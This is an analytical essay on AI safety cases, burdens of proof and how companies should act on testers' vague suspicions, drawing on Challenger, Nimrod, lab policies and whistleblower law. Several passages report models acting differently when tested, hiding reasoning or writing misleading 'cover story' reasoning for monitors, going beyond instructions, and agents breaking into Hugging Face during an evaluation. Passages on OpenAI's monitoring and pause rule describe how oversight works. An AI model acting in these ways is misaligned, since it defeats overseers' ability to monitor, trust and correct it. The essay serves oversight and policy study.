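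At five major updates a year, a company would need 12 years to collect 60 cases. It can learn much faster by planting faults. Engineers could train 20 slightly sycophantic or dishonest versions of a model, mix them with 20 ordinary versions, and ask the testers which ones feel wrong. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a related experiment, in which four teams had three days to investigate a model trained to pursue an objective unknown to them. Three teams found the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data.

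Those teams used technical tools as well as talking to the model, so their success is little evidence about gut feelings. But the same method would work for vibe checks. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, and half the models in such an exercise are faulty, far more than in real life. The company should therefore carry over only the ratio between how often testers flag faulty versions and how often they flag ordinary ones, and apply it to its own estimate of how often real updates go wrong. If testers flag 14 of the 20 faulty versions and five of the 20 ordinary ones, they flag faulty versions 2.8 times as often. With a real fault rate of 5%, a warning would then mean about a 13% chance that the update is faulty.

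The exercise would also train the testers. They could learn the result of each guess the same day, and repeat the exercise whenever a new family of models appears. That would give them the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for skilled intuition. Testers seldom get such feedback from real releases.

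## The written case for safety and the burden of proof

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence such as test scores and testers' opinions, that a model is safe enough to use. Somebody has to make this argument because the evidence does not settle the question by itself. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

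### A small example

A safety case starts from a main claim and breaks it down into supporting claims, each with its own evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports these claims and why together they support the main claim. The author should also list the assumptions, which the case relies on but does not show to be true.

Suppose a company wants 300 of its engineers to use a new model as a programming assistant for three months. Its main claim is that this is very unlikely to cause serious harm.

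| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the work that staff will give the model | 98 of 100 requests sampled from staff's use of the previous model were of a kind the company had tested | Staff will use the new model as they used the old one |
| The model rarely goes beyond its instructions | It did so in three of 5,000 test sessions | It behaves in use as it does in tests |
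| Monitoring would stop it before it did serious damage | The monitor caught 196 of 200 acts of misbehaviour that engineers had planted | Real misbehaviour would look like the planted kind |

The main claim needs all three. If a reviewer thinks each is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

If a safety case depends on three independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one is false. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails, so this is not the chance of a disaster. But longer arguments are more likely to contain a false claim than they seem. With 20 such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%.

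The claims may also share a flaw. If the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, the company has learned little about the model's ordinary behaviour, and all three claims could fail together. If there is a 10% chance of this flaw and the reviewer overlooked it when she chose her figures of 95%, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from 86% to about 77%.

If she had already allowed for the flaw, the effect is the opposite. Suppose four of the five percentage points of doubt about each claim come from the same flaw. The claims then tend to fail together, so the chance that all of them hold rises to about 93%.

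A shared flaw does much more damage when a company has several safeguards and any one of them would be enough. If three such safeguards fail independently, each with a 5% chance, all three fail in one case out of 8,000. If four of those five percentage points come from a shared flaw, all three fail in about one case out of 25. A company that counts its safeguards therefore needs to know what could defeat them all at once. A model that manipulates the evidence about its own safety could do so, and Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments.

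### What the document leaves to judgement

If each of the 300 engineers runs ten sessions a day for 60 working days, there will be 180,000 sessions. At the tested rate, the model will go beyond its instructions in about 108 of them, and the monitor will miss about two. The company must judge whether two unnoticed incidents are acceptable, which depends on what the model could do in them. It must also judge whether the planted misbehaviour was realistic.

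But a colleague can now see where those judgements are and challenge them one at a time, which she couldn't do if someone had merely told her that the model seemed ready. She might point out that the engineers who planted the 200 acts had also designed the monitor, so they probably planted the kinds they expected it to catch.

If staff had written out the argument for releasing OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one step would have been that good user ratings showed the model had improved. Testers who felt vaguely uneasy about the model would then have had a specific claim to question.

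A written case for safety cannot show that its list of dangers is complete, so it may address every item and still miss a danger that nobody thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about this habit of listing risks and then answering each one.

### The Challenger teleconference

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter, and a standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the developer must show that the model is at least 95% likely to be safe, the developer cannot release it. If an objector must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the release goes ahead.

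The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch is the best-known example of how much the burden of proof can matter. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a very cold morning forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spoke with NASA by teleconference. They recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C).

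The engineers could quantify some of their reasons. In laboratory tests, a compressed ring at 100°F kept its seal as the gap around it widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had blown past a ring and left black soot. But gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and small-scale tests at 30°F had shown no leaks.

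Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the danger. He later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that he had known only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior manager told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

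Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of a normal flight review. They could not do that, because no shuttle had flown with O-rings near 29°F. For the same reason, nobody could have proved that the launch was safe, so the usual burden of proof would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with existing records. The discussion compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The Commission's report (1986) added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. That figure somewhat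 overstates the evidence, because the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later used data from before the accident to estimate the chance of catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with 2% or more at 60°F. A rough number was therefore possible, though perhaps not in one evening. The engineers had specific facts that others could check, which is all that *Terry v. Ohio* required of a police officer, so demanding a probability as well was a much stricter test.

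In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules, contrary to the popular story that they broke the rules under schedule pressure and overruled engineers who knew better. For years, both engineers and managers had examined damage to the O-rings and approved the next flight, each time accepting a little more damage as normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

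In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers questioned Thiokol's recommendation as severely as they usually questioned arguments for launching. They also found real inconsistencies in it, and observations without numbers carried little weight in NASA's engineering culture. This is compatible with Boisjoly's complaint, because the same severe questioning that makes a launch less likely when applied to a proposal to launch makes it more likely when applied to an objection.

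The earlier reviews had also approved the rings, and the engineers now had to overturn that approval. AI testers can end up in a similar position. If a company has cleared a model for training and then for internal use, a tester who objects to its public release may have to explain why she disagrees with two previous decisions, unless the company requires a new argument at each stage.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

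In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. Similarly, when an alert indicated a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

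OpenAI's September proposals for documenting the safety of training runs would make this more systematic. The company admits that making a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds complexity. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese summary of the guidelines, the case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk separately in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond.

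The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If anyone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run. According to 卜, the company was still implementing these measures internally.

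These rules address several of the problems at Thiokol. One unconvinced leader can stop a run, dissenters do not have to raise their objections unprompted, and new evidence can reopen an earlier approval. But only executives hold vetoes, just as only executives voted at Thiokol. thezvi would ideally extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He considers the guidelines a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

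In November, OpenAI described safety reviews for the stages after training, which at least give it an opportunity to ask for a new argument. However, a review need not involve a full safety case, and no complete safety case for an OpenAI training run seems to be public as of early December 2026.

OpenAI's proposed shared limits on capability would extend this burden to the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify what standard of proof they would have to meet.

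Anthropic also recommends that any AI developer whose models cross a capability threshold make a "strong argument" that it has contained the danger. What the argument must cover depends on the threshold. For AI systems that a company relies on heavily, the developer should argue that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. As long as such sabotage is barely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models are unable to do. For automated research, the argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

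Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but does not promise to follow them all regardless of what competitors do. It makes two conditional promises. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument, and delay development and deployment until it had that argument. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments themselves. Anthropic would then match their overall level of protection, and delay until it could do so.

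The burden of proof in these promises is on the case for waiting. Neither promise takes effect if Anthropic is unsure how far ahead it is or how good its competitors' safeguards are. That was probably the situation in December 2026, since OpenAI was close behind or level in capability and still working towards safety cases. Anthropic can still pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

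Its reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That could justify going ahead without a strong argument that the model is safe, but it does not make the model safer, so a company in this position should state plainly that it lacks such an argument. Anthropic partly provides for this in its policy, where it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

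### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had mostly completed by 2004.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The document covered the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft but rated it improbable. When BAE handed over its work, it did not tell the Ministry of Defence that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave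 concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

An obvious objection to safety cases is that the author usually wants approval. BAE wanted to finish the job, and an AI company's training team wants to train its model. The author also chooses the evidence. The engineer and safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. Thirty years of flying looked like strong evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but the hot pipe and the mid-air refuelling equipment were both added after the original design. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it relies on a previous model's good record after giving the new one much wider access.

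Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a capable team could write a persuasive safety case for 90% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. A persuasive case then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. Now suppose a hostile reader finds a fatal flaw in three-quarters of the persuasive cases for dangerous models, and wrongly rejects one in ten of those for safe models. If a case survives this reader, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2%, so most of the reassurance comes from the attempt to refute the case.

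This supports OpenAI's plan to have someone write a dissent, provided the dissenter's career does not depend on the training team. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make their writers think about what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. Anthropic similarly promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

Such measures may do little if staff treat the exercise as a formality. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and then argued in an October 3, 2026 essay that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture, especially its rush from one launch to the next, more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.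 Robinson is only one former employee, but he wrote this kind of document, and his complaint resembles Haddon-Cave's.

There is also no agreed standard for how strong an argument has to be. For airliners, regulators expect failures that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a figure by testing parts and counting failures. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim about automated research, which suggests that competent readers can also disagree about a single document.

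### Outside readers

The ministry had already hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the Nimrod project's independent adviser. QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports, sent a poorly briefed employee to a crucial meeting and later endorsed the work. An outside reviewer therefore helps only if it reads the case, understands the subject and has reason to object.

Anthropic's rules for its full external reviews address some of this. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. They then have 30 days to comment publicly. However, they may receive the report up to a week after the board does, by which time the company's officers have normally made their decision. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. It describes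 the practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist.

Embedded assessors can look at evidence that the author of a safety case left out. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims, such as whether training has encouraged models to subvert human control and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Claims like these would naturally support a safety case. Transluce's smaller pilot lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation, and the two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

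Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can therefore disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

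The assignments leave gaps. METR's is narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They may therefore have a grievance, but they also know how the company deals with outsiders. Apollo's pilot will run into 2027, and as of early December 2026 it is too soon to tell how much any of the assessors will find.

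Separate reviewers also do not create a common standard, but a proposed industry body might. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model might have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

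OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By September 28 the body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The founders hoped to establish it by early 2027. In early December 2026 it still seems to be only a plan, with no published standard for what counts as a strong enough safety argument.

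An authority that saw every leading developer's arguments could compare them, and its decisions could gradually clarify what "strong" means, much as court rulings have for "reasonable". But the companies paying for it might also shape its standards, as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* might have done if they had run a radio inspectorate. The authority's independent majority is meant to prevent this. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, which would not depend on the companies' consent.

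Timing would be a problem under either plan. The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology gave participants eight weeks, so a reviewer with 30 days could not repeat it and would have to rely largely on the developer's evidence. A check before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when there was no release to review.

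## What a suspicion should be allowed to trigger

People write safety cases when they want to go ahead with a model, but a tester who wants them to stop because of a vague worry usually has much less to show. One proposal is that a company should require stronger grounds for actions that have greater consequences and are harder to reverse. A tester's unease would be enough for more testing or a pause of a few days. Holding the model back for longer would require facts that others can check, and releasing it would require a full argument that it is safe.

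No developer seems to apply this proposal to the whole life of a model, but parts of the law work similarly. In *Terry v. Ohio*, a hunch was enough for the detective to keep watching, and specific facts justified a pat-down, but an arrest would have required stronger grounds. California's SB 53 also sets different standards for different steps when employees sue over retaliation. According to the text on FindLaw, a court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule. To win the case, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment.

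Whether a release can be undone also matters. A company should need a stronger argument to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, than to run the same model on its own servers, because it cannot get published copies back. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own servers.

If a release always requires a full argument, the middle step is unnecessary until somebody supplies one, because nobody needs facts to hold the model back. Facts become important once the company has accepted an argument and set a launch date, because the tester is then trying to reopen a decision. The engineers were in that position on the night before the Challenger launch. Under this proposal, their unease about the cold would have given them enough time to compare all the earlier flights by temperature, and that comparison would have justified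 a longer delay.

### When a flag justifies a delay

Suppose 5% of a company's candidate models have a serious fault. Its testers flag 60% of the faulty models and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they flag 30 of the 50 faulty models and about 143 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is therefore

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.1425) ≈ 0.17.

If releasing a faulty model costs $200 million, and a delay that would prevent the harm costs $20 million, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10%. About one in six flagged models is faulty, so a flag justifies a delay even though most flagged models are sound. If the testers still caught only 60% of faulty models but flagged more than about 28% of sound ones, the chance that a flagged model was faulty would fall below 10%, and a flag would no longer justify a delay.

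This assumes that the delay prevents the harm. If engineers find only half the faults during the delay, the break-even chance doubles to 20%, and a flag alone no longer justifies the delay. A company that postpones a launch for a month without looking for the problem gains almost nothing.

The company may do better to test a flagged model before deciding whether to delay its launch. Suppose a further test costs $3 million, catches 80% of faults and wrongly fails 5% of sound models. A flagged model that fails the test has a 77% chance of being faulty, while one that passes has about a 4% chance. The expected cost for a flagged model is about $35 million if the company releases it immediately, $20 million if it delays the launch, and $14 million if it runs the test and delays only after a failure. For an unflagged model, the test costs slightly more than it saves. On these figures, the company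 should run the test on all flagged models but not on unflagged ones.

The answer changes if the harm is much larger, say 1,000 times as bad as the delay. The break-even chance is then 0.1%. An unflagged model has a 2.4% chance of being faulty, and passing the test lowers this only to about 0.5%. A company facing a danger on that scale therefore cannot clear a model just because nobody flagged it. This is probably the best reason to require a full argument before release.

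### From unease to a test

A tester who feels that a model is evasive should record this before she sees any scores, because she may dismiss the worry after seeing a good one. She can then look through her conversations for the moments that bothered her. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the model opened a file in several of them and then denied it. She can test for this by giving the model a task that requires opening a certain file, asking which files it opened, and counting a failure whenever the answer contradicts the log. A second person runs the test 100 times on this model and 100 times on the previous one, without knowing which is which. The conversations must be new, because she picked the old ones for looking bad. If the new model fails 16 times and the old one three times, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons if both models were equally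 likely to fail.

If the test finds nothing, the company has cleared the model only of lying about files. It should ask the tester whether the test covers what worried her, since she may have been reacting to something else.

Some questions, such as whether an answer is evasive, cannot be settled from a log and need human judgement. For these, the company should check that two readers mark the same conversations. The percentage of conversations on which they agree is misleading when faults are rare. Two readers who each mark ten of 100 conversations, with none in common, still agree on the other 80. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce. These two readers would score about −0.1. If eight of the ten conversations each reader marked were the same, they would score 0.78.

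Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, used this statistic to check whether they had turned expert opinion into usable rules. They work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, and they tested their method on AI answers about the news. They showed senior experts actual answers and asked which details had influenced their judgement and what would have changed it. They adapted their interview techniques from the work of Gary Klein, who studied intuition with Kahneman. The researchers turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Two specialists who had not helped write the standards then applied them separately.

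The researchers aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 for agreement among the specialists. On new examples, the specialists scored 0.83 when classifying the sources an answer cited, 0.72 when judging whether the answer was neutral, and only 0.65 on the direction of any political bias. When agreement was too low, the researchers took this as a sign that the standard might be unclear and revised it. Once the standards were final, they adjusted only the automated judge they were building to apply them, so they could not redefine a good answer to suit the software.

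The automated judge agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a similar scale. Two AI systems that had written their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison somewhat favours the expert method, because nobody had told those two systems what the experts counted as a bad source. It still suggests that a company should not expect an AI system to guess what its testers mean by "evasive".

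The method could help testers explain their worries, but these results provide little evidence about whether it would work for release decisions. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that each new subject needs its own experts and standards, and that expert consensus is not the same as truth. They also had a senior expert settle disagreements so that each example had a single label. A company testing a model should record any disagreement, because a dissenter may have noticed something the others missed.

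### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026, an unconfirmed suspicion raised by software can stop work. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

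OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary is at stake, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause. In OpenAI's account, people have to carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) called it automatic. Fortune also reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

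The rule covers reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, which preceded Astra. The more resources a response takes, the stronger the grounds it requires. A lightweight detector checks everything, a more resource-intensive investigator checks what looks odd, and only the most serious alerts interrupt people.

OpenAI's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose one monitored run in 1,000 crosses a boundary, and the system catches 95% of these but also raises an alert on 0.5% of harmless runs. Only about 16% of alerts would then be real. If staff recognised every real violation and cleared four-fifths of the false alarms within the half-hour, about half of the resulting pauses would be justified. That seems acceptable for a pause that OpenAI can reverse the same day. The larger danger is that staff who see five false alarms for every real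 one will start to assume the next is false too, so it helps that OpenAI requires them to settle each alert conclusively.

A company could adopt a similar rule for its testers. If one of them flagged a launch, it would wait two working days unless someone showed that the concern was mistaken. OpenAI does not seem to have let a human tester's concern delay a launch in this way.

### What an employee must believe to be protected

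A company can also ignore or punish a worried employee. Whether the law protects her depends partly on what she believed and how good her reasons were. SB 53 sets two standards, and the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would set another. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches.

| Rule | Belief required | What the report must concern |
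|---|---|---|
| SB 53, access to the company's anonymous channel | Good faith | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Reasonable cause to believe | The same |
| Proposed federal Act | Reasonable belief | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI |
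| EU directive | Reasonable grounds to believe | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers |

Under SB 53, an employee may use the anonymous channel if she sincerely believes there is a danger. But if the company identifies her and punishes her, she has no claim under that section unless her belief was also reasonable, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. An internal report does the company little harm and gives it a chance to check, so good faith should be enough for protection too. A stricter standard makes more sense for reports to an outside authority, because a mistaken one can do more damage.

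SB 53 also requires her to believe that the danger meets the Act's high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI expects this to discourage reports, since an employee can rarely estimate such harm, and notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify. The protection for reporting dangers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming. California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report the company if they reasonably believe it has broken the law, including SB 53.

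Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her the same way without the report. This helps her a good deal, because the company knows why it acted and she usually has to infer the reason.

The federal bill covers contractors and former workers and sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the bill's danger standard better suited to AI than California's. They note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe. However, the bill's definition refers to a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger, not to the danger itself. Read literally, it might not protect a tester who reports a danger before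 the company has had a chance to respond. A court might well read it more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says the bill requires only good faith, but the bill's text requires a reasonable belief, which is a harder standard to meet for someone who is sincere but cannot explain her worry. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

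The EU directive protects people who report information that turns out to be wrong, including reasonable suspicions, provided they had reasonable grounds to think it was true when they reported it. It sets stricter conditions for going public. Usually, the person must have first reported to the authorities without result, or have reason to believe that the danger is imminent or obvious. But the directive covers breaches of law, so a tester worried about a dangerous model would have to connect her worry to a legal duty, such as a provider's duty under the AI Act to assess systemic risks.

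In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to include informal inquiries about possible breaches. This suits weak suspicions, because an employee who is unsure whether she has seen a breach can ask before accusing anyone. But the informal inquiries, like formal reports, cover only breaches of the policy.

### What the Axios sources can support

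In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported employees' warnings that some unreleased models were hard to control. Mills had at least two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies. The sources also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

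Neither company denied that there was a problem, but neither announced a general halt. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Exame notes that OpenAI had begun offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before, though this is not one of the unreleased models under debate.

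Two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real and goes beyond a few unhappy people, but much weaker evidence of how many employees share the concern. If the two companies had 10,000 staff between them and only 1% were worried, a reporter could still find 100 worried people. The sources may also be less independent than their number suggests, since several could be describing the same test or repeating what a colleague told them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* observes that the account names none of them, so a reader cannot check whether they are independent. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, so their anonymity does not count against their honesty.

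Under the rising scale, such an account is enough to justify questions from a board, an outside assessor or a legislator, but not enough by itself to justify a long ban on a particular model, because it does not identify the model or describe a test that someone else could repeat. US Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and hearing from them is roughly the right next step.

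The claim about cover stories deserves attention first because, if true, it weakens any safety argument that depends on monitoring what models write. Someone with access could also check it by comparing a model's written reasoning with its actions and internal activity. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI covers a closely related question.

### False alarms, vetoes and silence

A single uneasy tester could be wrong, and false alarms become more common when any of several people can delay a launch. Suppose four testers with the accuracy in the example above examine each model independently. Faulty models will get at least one flag 97% of the time, but sound models will too 48% of the time. If one flag is enough to delay a launch, a delayed model has just under a 10% chance of being faulty, so the benefits of delaying no longer quite outweigh the drawbacks.

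When exactly two of the four testers flag a model, the chance of a fault is about 16%. When only one does, it is about 2%, which is lower than before anyone tested the model. This calculation justifies ignoring a lone flag only if all four testers had the same chance to notice the fault. If one tester spent a day on long coding tasks and the others only chatted with the model, the others' failure to flag it is almost no evidence against what she saw. Someone should at least take an hour to ask her what she did before the others outvote her.

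A fair compromise is to let any tester start a short, fixed pause, such as two days, and renew it only if she has new facts. The company should not treat the end of the pause as proof that she was wrong. Otherwise she would have to prove the danger within two days, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove it in an evening. The people who want to release the model should answer her concern in writing, and a senior person who did not work on the model should decide whether the answer is good enough.

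Testers may also flag models to protect themselves. If managers blame them for every fault they miss but never for a false alarm, they will flag almost everything. Suppose they flag 90% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones. They now catch more faults, but a flagged model has only a 7% chance of being faulty, so a flag no longer justifies a delay.

Punishing false alarms would make testers hide their doubts. It is better to ask testers for the probability of a fault and score each estimate by the squared difference between it and the result, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. A tester who thinks the chance is 20% can expect a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.65 if she reports 90%, and 0.20 if she reports zero. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes. These scores become informative only after many models, so they should not affect anyone's pay after two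 or three launches.

The opposite danger is that people say nothing. Sayidali and colleagues write that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. An employee who sees that will want to be very sure before she speaks, even if no rule requires her to be sure.

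Requiring a tester to prove her concern before raising it would silence more people. Suppose testers could produce facts at once for only a third of the faulty models that worry them, and never for a sound one. The company would then avoid false alarms, but it would catch 20% of faulty models instead of 60%. With the costs used earlier, it would lose an average of $8.2 million per candidate model, compared with about $7.5 million if it delayed every flagged model, about $6.3 million if it first ran the $3 million test on each flagged model, and $10 million if it ignored the testers. The company can still insist on facts before a long delay, but it should pay for the search for them instead of expecting the tester to finish it before she speaks.
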